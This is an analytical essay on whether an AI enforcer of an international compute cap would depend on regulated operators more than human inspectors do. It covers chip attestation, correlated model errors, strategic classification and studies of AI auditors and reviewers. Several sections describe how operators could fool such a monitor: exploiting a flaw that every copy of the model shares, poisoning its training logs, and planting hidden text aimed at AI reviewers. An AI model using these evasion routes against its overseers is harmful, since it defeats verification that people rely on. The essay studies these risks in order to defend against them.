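Most of the optimistic arguments so far concern how the enforcer could find things out or judge them better. Under some conditions it might not need to, because the monitored parties would choose to tell it everything. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, and found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may get that information without competition.

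Suppose four data centres each have a thousand chips and can each perform about 10 × 10^23 operations in a month. In units of 10^23 operations, operator A has done 0 without a licence, B has done 6, C has done 8 and D has done 9. An operator can prove an upper limit on its unlicensed computing by opening records that show what some of its chips were doing. Anything it leaves unexplained could have been unlicensed. B can therefore prove that it did at most 6, or a looser limit such as at most 8, but it cannot prove that it did at most 5, because that is false. The enforcer will cut each operator's permitted hours next month in proportion to its estimate of that operator's unlicensed computing, so every operator wants a low estimate.

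If the enforcer assumes the worst that each report allows, it treats an operator that proves "at most 8" as having done 8, and one that reports nothing as having done 10. Every operator then does best by proving its exact figure, since a vaguer report raises the estimate.

A more trusting enforcer would reach nearly the same result, though this approach may seem harsh on operators that stay silent for innocent reasons. Suppose the enforcer knows the four figures but not which belongs to whom, and treats each silent operator as average. If all four are silent, it estimates 5.75 for each. A has done nothing wrong and will prove it. The average for the other three is then 7.67, so B gains by proving its 6. That leaves C and D with an average of 8.5, so C proves its 8. The enforcer can then work out that D, the only operator still silent, has a figure of 9.

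The enforcer in this example still depends on the operators for all its evidence, but the dependence no longer does any harm.

The result holds only under strong conditions. Operators must be able to prove what they report, because if B could falsely claim to have done nothing, its report would be worthless. The enforcer must also know what to ask about. If it did not realise that an operator could continue a run at a second site, it would not notice if the report left that site out. And it must know what each party wants, or it cannot tell which assumption is the worst. An operator usually wants to appear to have done little unlicensed computing, but a government hoping to deter a rival might prefer to appear to have done a lot. Silence is also harder to interpret when proof is expensive, a problem that *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009) discusses for ordinary markets.

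Milgrom and Roberts find that competition between sources is generally not enough to make up for a decision-maker's naivety or lack of information. However, competition can reduce the need for knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side will want to reveal what the other wants to hide. It can also do so if the decision-maker is trying to serve the parties' own interests. Otherwise, good decisions require both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

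Rival states would often be opposed in this way. If China had proof that an American company was splitting its runs, it would probably hand the proof to the enforcer. Rival companies are less dependable because, although they compete for customers, they may all prefer a looser cap. If every operator benefits from splitting runs, none has much reason to explain to the enforcer how it is done.

An AI enforcer would probably be good at being sceptical. Its developers could train it to assume the worst consistently, without the awkwardness a human official might feel about treating a friendly manager's silence as an admission. Knowing what to ask would be harder, because that depends on what operators can do, and their methods will change.

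### Proof without exposing secrets

An operator cannot simply open its records to prove its figure, because the records may contain trade secrets or military work. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* reports that sceptics expect countries to refuse any monitoring that might leak such secrets. Researchers have therefore proposed several devices that would prove certain facts about a data centre without revealing everything. In June 2026, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, two US think tanks, described the progress of most of these devices in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*.

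One proposal is to use the chips themselves to verify what an operator has run on them. Chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia already contain a protected area that can take a digital fingerprint of a program and sign it with a secret key. An operator can keep its logs private and publish only their fingerprint. If it later shows the logs to an inspector, the inspector can confirm that nobody has altered them. The chipmaker builds in this feature, but the operator decides whether to use it. That suits the disclosure argument quite well, because an honest operator could prove what it had done, and the enforcer could draw its own conclusions about operators that offered no proof.

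The weakness is that the operator also has physical possession of the chips. Fist says today's features could support a workable but extremely brittle system, which a determined owner could break. Egan thinks it will take well over a year to make such devices robust against tampering by a state. Changing the chips would take longer still, because manufacturers fix a design about a year before production starts, and the new chips would need at least another year to make up most of the world's computing power. Even a design that was ready in June 2026 would therefore not be widespread before mid-2028. Fist also believes fewer than 50 people in the world are working on the engineering.

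Signed records would make the enforcer less dependent on operators but more dependent on chipmakers. According to Fist, Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of those. This makes it easier to introduce a new feature everywhere, because only a few companies have to agree to it. But Nvidia makes its money selling chips to the operators, so it is not a neutral source either. China and the United States might also distrust records signed by each other's chips. *If you can't trust then verify* points out that in decades of arms-control talks, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, although each was willing to trust its own.

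A signature shows what one chip did, but not whether the operator has other chips. To check that, the enforcer needs to know where the chips are. Nvidia has developed a way to check a chip's location, and other companies are starting to offer this as a service. A server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by copying the chip's secret key to a machine nearer the server. The enforcer, or someone it trusted, would have to run the servers. Egan says the feature is simple to switch on. At the time of the interview, the US Congress was considering the CHIP Security Act, a bill to address chip smuggling.

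Human inspectors could check locations too. Fist estimates that about 10,000 random inspections a year would give 90% confidence that the world's roughly 20 million AI chips were where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, carries out about 3,000 a year. If each inspection covered one randomly chosen chip, 10,000 inspections would have a 90% chance of exposing the diversion of 4,600 chips, but only a 39% chance if 1,000 chips were diverted, enough to reach the treaty's cap in a month. Inspectors who checked a whole room at a time would do better. But neither inspectors nor timed messages can check a chip that isn't on the list, and Egan thinks there is probably already a lot of untracked computing power in the world.

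An enforcer could monitor the chips' activity from outside the chips. Cloud companies already collect data on how much energy their chips use and how busy they are. Egan says early research suggests that such data can distinguish training a model from running a finished one. That would not be enough to tell a permitted training run from a banned one, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk on MIRI's proposed treaty, acknowledges how hard it is to separate dangerous AI work from harmless work. The cloud company also controls the data, so several organisations are developing separate devices, still at an early stage, that could sit next to the chips in existing data centres. The operator would have to let someone install and service these devices, and might try to manipulate what they measure, as some polluters have done with automated monitors.

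Leaving monitoring equipment in place has good precedents. The IAEA keeps cameras and tamper-evident seals at declared nuclear sites, and Uppsala University found that international inspection bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as states that inspect each other directly. Uppsala recommends a similar arrangement for AI, with continuous monitoring of computing power and site visits as a backup. An international body may also be the best candidate to own and maintain the devices. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that adversaries relied disproportionately on such bodies for inspections, which suggests that the inspector's credibility matters. In the near term, though, the paper would give priority to governments overseeing their own AI companies while the groundwork for an international body is laid.

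The most impressive precedent is the monitoring network for the treaty banning nuclear tests, which uses seismic stations around the world to detect underground explosions with very little cooperation from the country being monitored. Egan recalls that a physicist at RAND, an American research institute, was among those who doubted that the stations could tell a test from an earthquake, and that these doubts slowed progress towards a ban. The network has since detected all six North Korean tests. Optimists hope for this kind of independent evidence, but a training run doesn't send seismic waves into other countries. The closest equivalents are its heat and power use, which satellites can miss at a small site.

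A final proposal is an inspector that sees everything but reports only a verdict. In a simple precedent, again from arms control, American inspectors at a Soviet missile factory used an X-ray scanner called CargoScan to measure the diameter of missiles leaving by rail. The diameter was enough to identify a banned type without revealing the rest of the design. Lawfare describes a digital version, in which two states agree on a program, one runs it on its secret data, and the other sees only the result. Cryptography lets the second state confirm that the first ran the agreed program on the right data. The basic methods are decades old, but no AI treaty yet uses them. Fist suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could start by trying out verification technology on each other.

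An AI enforcer could inspect secret material more safely than a human, because its memory can be erased afterwards. Shulman makes the same point about robot nannies, which could delete a family's confidential information. A state might let an AI system read military records that it would never show a human official, if it knew that the system would report only "compliant" or "non-compliant" and then erase its memory. However, a data centre's operator could tamper with the system if it ran on the operator's own computers, and running it elsewhere would mean sending the secrets off site. One possible compromise is to run it inside the data centre on two machines, one built by each side, and to accept the verdict only if they agree.

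The treaty's members would then see a verdict but not the evidence behind it, much like the principal who receives a report and cannot check its accuracy. They could at least test the inspector in advance by having a friendly operator carry out unlicensed runs, hide them as well as it could, and count how many the inspector found.

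## The view that an AI enforcer would depend on its sources more than officials do

Testing an AI inspector with hidden runs would show how often it fails, but not whether human officials would fail less often. They might, because an official who visits a data centre can notice a new power cable or hear a technician complain about overtime, while an AI enforcer has only what reaches it as data. Copies of one model would also probably judge every site, so a mistake at one site would recur at the others. Nobody seems to have made this whole argument about AI enforcers in particular, and most of the evidence comes from AI systems that grade text, review papers or audit accounts.

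### What the inputs leave out

Officials also know only what they see, hear and read, but they learn a good deal without asking for it. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models assess compliance with the EU's AI Act, gives the model a single technical document for each system. The experts its developers interviewed said that human assessors may use a wider range of material and have several exchanges with the company. The developers chose one document to keep the benchmark simple. A real AI enforcer could ask for more, but it would first have to suspect that more existed.

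Even a truthful answer can mislead an AI enforcer. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a database search that returns only the first matching record, so the result looks the same whether one record matches or two. If an operator had registered two clusters of chips under the same licence number, an enforcer using such a search to look up the licence would find only one, whereas an official who had visited the site might remember two buildings.

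Records that the operator writes itself are the hardest case. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets out what is needed to check a claim about an AI agent's conduct, and the same reasoning applies to data centres. Before anyone can check the claim that a site ran only licensed training in March, someone has to specify the rule, the machines and dates the claim covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and how they lead to a verdict. One authentic record of an unlicensed run is then enough to contradict the claim. To support it, the enforcer needs evidence that the records cover every run, from a source the operator does not write. Without such a source, and with no violation on record, the correct verdict is "undecidable".

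Signed logs do not solve this problem, because a signature cannot show that the operator entered everything. *Hearsay* (2026) makes the same point about the software that runs AI agents and writes its own account of what they did. The paper's method of checking such accounts flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of 84 clean ones, but an alteration is easier to find than an event that nobody recorded.

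All this also applies to officials who work from the same logs, but an official who visits a site gathers a little independent evidence just by being there. An AI enforcer could get such evidence from cameras or from inspectors who reported to it. A narrow rule would also help. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that an inspector can verify physical quantities, such as the number of chips, without being as capable as the party under inspection.

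### One flaw and many evaders

Different officials tend to make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises the concern that if institutions all use one model, their errors become perfectly correlated.

If an enforcer has a 10% chance of missing each of five breaches and its errors are independent, it will miss all five once in 100,000 cases. But if the errors share a cause, such as a kind of log that the enforcer always misreads, it can miss all five as often as one time in ten.

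Whether errors are independent or fully shared, the enforcer misses an average of half a breach in every five. With fully shared errors it catches all five more often, 90% of the time instead of 59%. Shared errors are harmful because of what follows a miss or a catch. If an operator has spread one banned run over five sites, catching it at any of them exposes the whole scheme, and independent errors make at least one catch almost certain. Also, once one operator notices what the model misreads, others can learn to exploit the same flaw, and the miss rate for that kind of breach climbs from 10% towards 100%.

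*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can be the best available to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent evaluators would.

The natural reply is to use several different models, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much that helps. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the study treated the majority label as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

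Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey statistics. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of r, the judges count as k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges counted as 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step made the problem slightly worse, because they then shared more of their mistakes.

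Kohli estimates that panels of ten people on the same kinds of task were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. That favours officials, but the comparison is generous to people because a human majority defined the right answer. The models did no better on a different task with answers fixed in advance, where they were worth 2.0 independent judges, but that test included no human panel.

Other measurements point the same way, with some variation:

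| Study | Judges or forecasters | Worth, in independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 developers | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 openly available models | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 configurations from several model families | 2.6 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) | 10 copies of one model | 1.4 |

The bottom row suggests that differently briefed copies of one model would add less than their number implies. Using a variety of models helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the full panel did better than any single judge. In Kohli's main tests, however, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel.

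Choosing the best model from each of several companies may be the wrong way to get variety. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when they came from different companies.

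Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that all such figures depend on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one includes. For example, two judges may both fail because a question is hard. Kohli adjusted for difficulty and found that it explained only a minor part of the shortfall. Still, none of these figures comes from compliance work, so the figure for an enforcer could be quite different.

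Adding people may bring more varied judgments than adding models. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed with each other on legal tasks much more than models did, across different model families and prompts. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes an experiment at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, which found that a second committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the first accepted. An operator could not count on the same trick working twice on officials who vary this much, but the variation could also lead to unfair treatment of honest operators. Officials who disagree may still share a bias. *Man and machine* (2026) reports an estimate that at least 20% of the judges in one study made systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants would misbehave if released.

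### Decisions that reveal the rule

An enforcer that makes thousands of consistent decisions also gives operators thousands of clues about where it draws the line. The theory of how they respond is called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game in which one player, Jury, publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. The other player, Contestant, sees the rule and may change its features, at a cost, before Jury judges it. Jury wants to classify every case by its original features. Contestant wants to be accepted, but will not make changes that cost more than acceptance is worth.

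Suppose the enforcer uses what operators submit to score each data centre from 0 to 100 for signs of unlicensed training. A true score above 50 means a breach, and the enforcer flags every site that reports more than 50. Lowering a reported score costs the operator 1 per point, for consultants and extra paperwork, and escaping a flag is worth 10. The operator of a site with a true score of 57 will pay 7 to report 50. The operator of a site at 63 would have to pay 13, which is more than escaping the flag is worth, and so will not do it. Sites with true scores up to 60 therefore pass.

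The enforcer can catch them by moving the line to 40. A site must then get its score down to 40, which is worth paying for only if its true score is below 50, so the enforcer flags every breach. But honest sites between 40 and 50 must now pay an average of 5 to clear themselves. This solution is perfect for Jury because Jury's payoff in the model counts only correct classifications and leaves out the burden on honest sites.

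Hardt and colleagues do not consider keeping the line secret a robust solution. Information about a rule can leak, and outsiders can often work the rule out from its results. If 1,000 sites had scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and their operators compared outcomes, the highest score that passed and the lowest that was flagged would be only about 0.1 points apart. The outcomes would reveal much less if human officials each drew the line in a slightly different place. A treaty's members might also refuse to be judged by a secret rule.

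Randomness works better than secrecy in this example. The enforcer could announce that it will pick a new cutoff for each site at random between 40 and 50, with every value equally likely. An operator who lowers a report by one point within that range then loses 1 and raises the chance of passing by 10 percentage points, which is also worth 1, so operators gain nothing by altering their reports.

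| Flagging line | Sites in breach (true score 50 to 60) | Honest sites (true score 40 to 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50 | Pass, after paying 5 on average | Pass at no cost |
| Fixed at 40 | Draw a flag | Pass, after paying 5 on average |
| Random, from 40 to 50 | Draw a flag | Report truthfully, but half draw a flag |

An operator loses 10 when flagged, so honest sites lose 5 on average under the random line, the same as under the fixed line at 40. The random line keeps the reports true, which matters if the enforcer will later use them as a baseline. However, it also gives inspectors more false alarms to clear up.

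Both solutions require the enforcer to know what manipulation costs. If AI tools halve the cost to 0.5 per point, a fixed line at 40 again lets through sites with true scores up to 60. The enforcer would have to move the line to 30, and roughly twice as many honest sites would have to pay. However, Hardt and colleagues tested their method with deliberately inaccurate assumptions about cost, using data about spam from a Brazilian social network, and it still beat a standard classifier, even when there was only a little manipulation.

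Real cases involve more than one score, which makes the mathematics much harder. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do here. They also prove that no efficient method can do so for costs in general, assuming that P ≠ NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, under a similar assumption, that finding even a rule that no small adjustment would improve is computationally hard in general. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) covers the intermediate case where the enforcer reveals only that its rule is one of several, and shows that choosing the best set to reveal is also hard in general. These results concern worst cases, and an enforcer might do well with an approximate solution. They apply to human agencies too, but a human agency is less likely to apply one exact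 rule to everyone.

### Baselines and training data that the parties supply

An enforcer that learns from the logs it has accepted could come to treat rising power use as normal, just as it could with split runs. Suppose it compares each site's power use with the average it accepted the previous year, and tolerates a rise of 5%. If reported use rises by 5% every year, after ten years the enforcer will accept a level 63% above the original without ever raising an alarm, even if no operator planned this. Human offices' standards drift too, but probably at different speeds, so comparing offices may reveal how far one has slipped. A model retrained on everybody's logs would change everywhere at once, so there would be no such differences to compare.

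Restoring an earlier copy of the enforcer would undo the drift, but the copy's baseline would go out of date. As chips became more efficient and operators used them in new ways, the copy would flag more and more honest sites. Somebody would have to decide which changes since the copy was made were legitimate, and the operators would be the best-informed people to ask.

Operators could also corrupt the training data on purpose. If they knew that this year's logs would train next year's enforcer, they could submit logs partly to influence it. There is no enforcer to test yet, so nobody knows how many such logs it would take to change an enforcer's behavior.

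Operators may also influence an enforcer indirectly, through its training. Developers often train one model on the scores that another model, the judge, gives to its answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass from the judge to the trained model through those scores. In one experiment, the researchers told a judge that it loved a particular animal. To check that the preference mattered, and not just the mention of the animal, they also compared judges whose instructions contained exactly the same words but with the likes and dislikes swapped. If attitudes to evidence can pass through scores in a similar way, a judge that had learned to trust operators' explanations could pass that trust on to an enforcer that had never read one.

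Accurate data can also mislead an enforcer if it includes too few violations. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) points out that more than 85% of published scientific results are positive, and suggests that a reviewer trained only on them may not recognize failure. The paper proposes an experiment to test this. Similarly, an enforcer might be trained on real logs that contain thousands of ordinary months and hardly any hidden runs, since the best-hidden runs would appear in the data as ordinary months. Developers could add staged violations, but only of kinds they had thought of.

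### Submissions written with AI

Operators will have AI tools of their own, and some evidence suggests that AI judges tend to choose text written by such tools. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, scientific paper or film. For products, the models chose the model-written description 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

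This is one of the few experiments that compare models directly with humans, and the gap is large. But the models are old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and choosing an attractive description is a very different task from checking a power log.

Żatuchin tested whether each model favoured its own writing in particular and found no such preference, or at least none larger than about 4 points. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did find favouritism in a different set-up, where four families of openly available models compared answers in 9,312 trials. Judges favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. If models mostly share the same taste in writing, an operator can use any good writing tool without knowing which model the enforcer runs on.

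The same judges were easily swayed by presentation. In Awuni and colleagues' trials, swapping the order of the two answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts. Labels can also sway AI judges. In one version of the experiment in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), they chose an AI-written literary passage over a human one 49.5% of the time when they did not know who had written which. Falsely labeling the AI's passage as human-written raised this to 60.6%. An enforcer might similarly give a report more weight because the operator says an engineer wrote it.

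Scientific peer review is perhaps the closest working example of AI judging material from people with a stake in the verdict. In the simulations of *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones, although the gap could partly reflect quality. Some human authors have already tried to influence AI reviewers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* recounts that organisers of the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference had to deal with papers containing hidden text meant to obtain favourable scores. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested the models of its time in a controlled experiment and found them still vulnerable to this sort of manipulation. Human reviewers would not see the hidden text, which gives officials a clear advantage here, but developers could remove most of that advantage by showing the AI enforcer only what a person would see.

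Company reports to outsiders raise a similar problem. Braun, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Language Models for Robust Greenwashing Detection*, note that existing language tools typically rely on surface patterns to tell concrete environmental action from vague claims. Special training made a model more robust to unfamiliar categories of claim but somewhat less flexible.

### Audits under pressure

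Auditing is more informative than product descriptions because it has a party under examination, a figure in dispute and a long record of research on human behaviour. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had AI models play a senior associate at an audit firm and estimate what a manufacturer should have set aside for costs such as bad debts or warranty claims. The manufacturer's own figure was always lower than the audit team's expectation. Somebody then told the model, without new evidence, that its estimate was too high or too low, and Wang recorded how far the estimate moved. The experiment covered twelve combinations of model and reasoning effort, with a total of 9,050 challenges.

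The client had little influence. When the manufacturer's chief financial officer called the estimate too high, GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not lower it in any of 252 trials. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, lowered it in about a third of trials, and the openly available Qwen3.8 did so in about a quarter. Hinting at a job with the client made the models less willing to lower the estimate, and most of them named the hint as a threat to their independence. In older experiments, human auditors shifted their judgements towards what the client wanted, within limits, but more recent findings are mixed. Wang's study had no human participants, so the comparison is between separate experiments.

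The models changed their estimates more readily when the challenge came from someone with no obvious stake. A challenge from the partner in charge of the audit moved the estimate in at least some trials in all twelve settings. A challenge from a reviewer at another firm did so in eleven, although GPT-6 and Opus nearly always moved only towards the more cautious figure. An operator might therefore have more success if an apparently neutral institute raised its objections.

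In half the trials, before any challenge, the models received three documents from the client supporting its figure, including a signed agreement. These documents moved the estimate more than the partner's challenge did in nine of the twelve settings. On a scale where 0 is the client's figure and 100 is the audit team's, GPT-6 Astra's average estimate was 100 without the documents and 30 with them. Opus's fell from 93 to 44. The models were not wrong to respond to evidence, as auditors should, but the client supplied it and the experiment gave them no way to check it with anyone else.

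A second experiment shows how often models accept false claims when they have no figure from another source. Balakavi (2026), in *Persuaded, Not Informed*, gave models transcripts of sales calls and asked whether each deal met the selling company's conditions. In 31 cases, the sales representative said the budget or delivery time was fine, but the company's price list or installation policy showed it was not. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1, read only the transcripts and accepted between 27 and 30 of these 31 deals.

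Wang's models could rely on the audit team's expectation, while Balakavi's had only the interested party's word. That probably explains much of the difference, though the tasks also differ in other ways. Balakavi could not show that the representatives' claims caused the errors, because removing a claim would have changed the rest of the conversation. The study also had no human comparison group, so it does not show whether a person given only the transcript would have been fooled as often or would have asked for the price list.

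Supplying the records did not fix the problem by itself. When GPT-4o-mini, an older model, was given the price list and policy, it found more of the real faults but also reported many that did not exist, and its fully correct answers fell from 41 in 100 to 18. The method that worked had the model extract the quantities, budget and deadline from the transcript, and ordinary software compare them with the records. This caught 25 to 28 of the 31 bad deals, depending on the model. An enforcer could check a cap on computation the same way, since adding up operations needs no judgment. But just as the software needed a price list, a treaty enforcer would need a record of chips and power that the operator did not write.

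Studies of AI in court, where the defendant is the interested party, do not show that machines are generally easier to sway than people. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), AI jurors chose a charge before and after reading the defendant's statement. In a sample of 25 cases, the statement tended to make their choice harsher, and 12 American volunteers leaned the same way. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that models were less prone than people to the halo effect, in which one good quality influences the whole judgment, but more prone to the virtuous-victim effect, a tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. An AI enforcer might therefore be less impressed by a famous company than an official would be, and more sympathetic to one that presented itself as a victim.

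### Retesting and newer models

Defenders of AI enforcement can fairly say that its flaws are easier to find and correct than those of officials. If a certain kind of log fools the enforcer 10% of the time, 29 planted examples have a 95% chance of exposing the flaw, and testers could run thousands overnight. One correction would then reach every copy, whereas retraining officials takes months. Wang recommends testing how an AI auditor responds to pressure before using it and again after every update, because the results apply only to the version tested. Results can vary even within one version. When Wang repeated the same challenges, the share of trials in which Haiku changed its estimate rose by 8 percentage points.

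Retesting finds only the flaws that testers think to look for. The operators will also be looking for flaws, and they have more money at stake. The members could pay outsiders for each new flaw they report, as software companies do, but an operator that found one might earn more by keeping it secret. A company that both ran data centres and supplied the enforcer's model would have a head start in finding them.

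Newer models resist some of this better. In Wang's experiment the most capable models withstood the client completely, and in Balakavi's the newer ones were much better at applying a price list once they had it. Claude Sonnet 5 got 76 of 100 cases fully right without software help, compared with 43 for GPT-4o-mini. But newer models showed no visible improvement when they had only the transcript. GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Fable 5.1 each accepted 29 of the 31 bad deals. Greater capability seems to help an enforcer use independent evidence more than it helps the enforcer work without it. It may also make shared errors worse, if the pattern Kim and colleagues found still holds.

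### An experiment to compare AI with officials

Wang suggests repeating the audit experiment with human participants. That would be a good start, but a single challenge cannot show capture, which develops over many decisions.

A fuller experiment could use data centres whose owners volunteer. An independent team would carry out unlicensed runs at some of them, so the experimenters would know which sites had breaches. Other teams would play the operators, write the submissions with the best AI tools available and earn money for every breach that went undetected. The experimenters would randomly assign each case to either experienced inspectors or an AI enforcer, with the same budget for questions and site visits. In half the cases, the inspectors or AI enforcer would also receive readings from the electricity company's meter.

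The experiment would need about 290 breaches each for the inspectors and the AI to reliably tell a miss rate of 20% from one of 30%, which makes it expensive. A cheaper version could use simulated sites, but this would remove much of what an inspector might notice by walking around. After each round, the operators' teams would see the verdicts and try again. If the amplification view is right, the AI's misses would rise faster from round to round than the inspectors' and would cluster in the same kinds of case.

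The cases without meter readings would measure dependence most directly. Suppose that inspectors missed 15% of breaches with the readings and 25% without them, while the AI missed 5% and 30%. The AI would depend more on this independent evidence than the inspectors did, but it would still be the better enforcer wherever the members could supply the readings.

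## The view that reliance on regulated parties is mostly useful

An AI enforcer that missed 30% of breaches when it had no independent readings would probably miss far more if it also refused to read what operators sent it. Some writers on regulation think scholars of capture overlook this kind of loss and too quickly condemn exchanges of information that often improve the rules.

### What firms tell a cooperative regulator

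Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, notes that a firm's own staff are usually the first to see a problem. Inspectors see only part of it and pass a shortened version to the officials who decide. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, had only about 4,000 inspectors for all the planes in the country. Airlines often collect safety information anyway, so they can share it easily, but they have little reason to volunteer anything that could lead to a penalty. Reiss argues that firms tell more to a regulator they expect to take their interests seriously. Punishing those that withhold information may work less well, because firms can respond by sending far too much, as Wagner describes.

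Her best example is the FAA's voluntary reporting programmes, which date from 1975. Airlines and their staff report safety problems, and in return the agency waives sanctions. The waiver generally excludes crimes and problems that an airline discloses because an inspection is coming. In 2001 the FAA adopted a formal rule against using voluntary reports to punish anyone or releasing them to outsiders, and airlines then used the programmes more. One scholar put the total at about 900,000 reports. Fatal accidents have become much rarer since the 1960s, but Reiss does not credit the programmes, because many other things changed too.

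Closeness has also gone wrong at the same agency. In 2007 many Southwest Airlines planes were found to be violating a safety directive, and some had fatigue cracks. An FAA inspector had apparently raised the alarm in 2003, but the agency's principal maintenance inspector was close to Southwest's managers and nothing happened. FAA staff also warned the airline of coming inspections. In an earlier book, Ralph Nader and Wesley Smith accused airlines of "pencil whipping", or lying in the paperwork that inspectors relied on.

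Reiss uses "capture" to mean a very close relationship in which an industry deliberately influences its regulator, whether or not the public suffers. Much of what she defends would not be capture in the sense of a lasting shift away from the rules' purpose. Her best example may not require a close relationship, because the airlines' main worry was punishment, which the 2001 rule addressed with a written promise. An AI enforcer could make the same promise without being close to the parties it monitors.

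She expects a close relationship to help most when an agency cannot easily get the information elsewhere. But that is also when a firm is most tempted to slant what it supplies, because nobody can check it. She therefore wants outsiders to supervise the regulator closely in such cases, and she thinks cooperation works better when backed by a credible threat of sanctions. She also suggests that junior staff and top executives are better sources than middle managers, who are under pressure to cut corners. These are proposals for research, and her article contains no new data.

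The airline example may make the case for cooperation look stronger than it is. Airlines do not want their planes to crash, and pilots have even more reason to prevent crashes because their own lives are at risk. An operator that hopes to train a larger model than the treaty allows has no similar interest in keeping to the cap, and a technician who keeps quiet about the run is in no physical danger.

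### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss suspect that people allege capture too easily. They want critics to provide better evidence of capture and to say how much harm it does.

In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if a regulation's benefits exceed its costs plus the value that capture destroys, and strong if they don't. If a treaty's benefits are worth 100 and its costs are 30, capture that destroys 40 is weak, because the treaty is still worth 30. Capture that destroys 80 is strong, because the members would be 10 better off without the treaty. The result depends on the treaty as well as on the amount of influence. If the costs were 95, a loss of only 10 would be strong capture. Weak capture calls for repairs, while strong capture may justify abolishing the regulation or starting again with a new agency.

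Carpenter and Moss argue that to prove capture of either kind, a critic must first state what the public interest required, specifically enough that the statement could be proved wrong. The critic must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the critic must provide evidence that the industry intended the move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Neither a motive nor a gain to the industry proves this. As the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

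Some famous cases fail this test. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed the influence of existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker searched the historical record and found no evidence of improper influence by the stations. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision. Carpenter and Moss think that the control of airline entry by the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now-defunct US agency, comes closest to meeting their standard, but even there they find proof of industry action hard to find.

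### Nursing home inspectors and electricity commissioners

Two empirical studies tested parts of the classic account, in which regulators come to side with an industry through long contact with it.

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) uses data on Australian nursing home inspectors to distinguish three attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems that homes had in meeting standards, and not believing in tough enforcement. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to favour a softer approach, and those who hoped to get a job in the industry were more likely to identify and sympathise with it. But neither the attitudes nor the career ties explained much of how tough inspectors actually were. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends more on the situation than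 on an inspector's background. They also see an advantage in hiring from the industry, because former insiders know the tricks that firms use.

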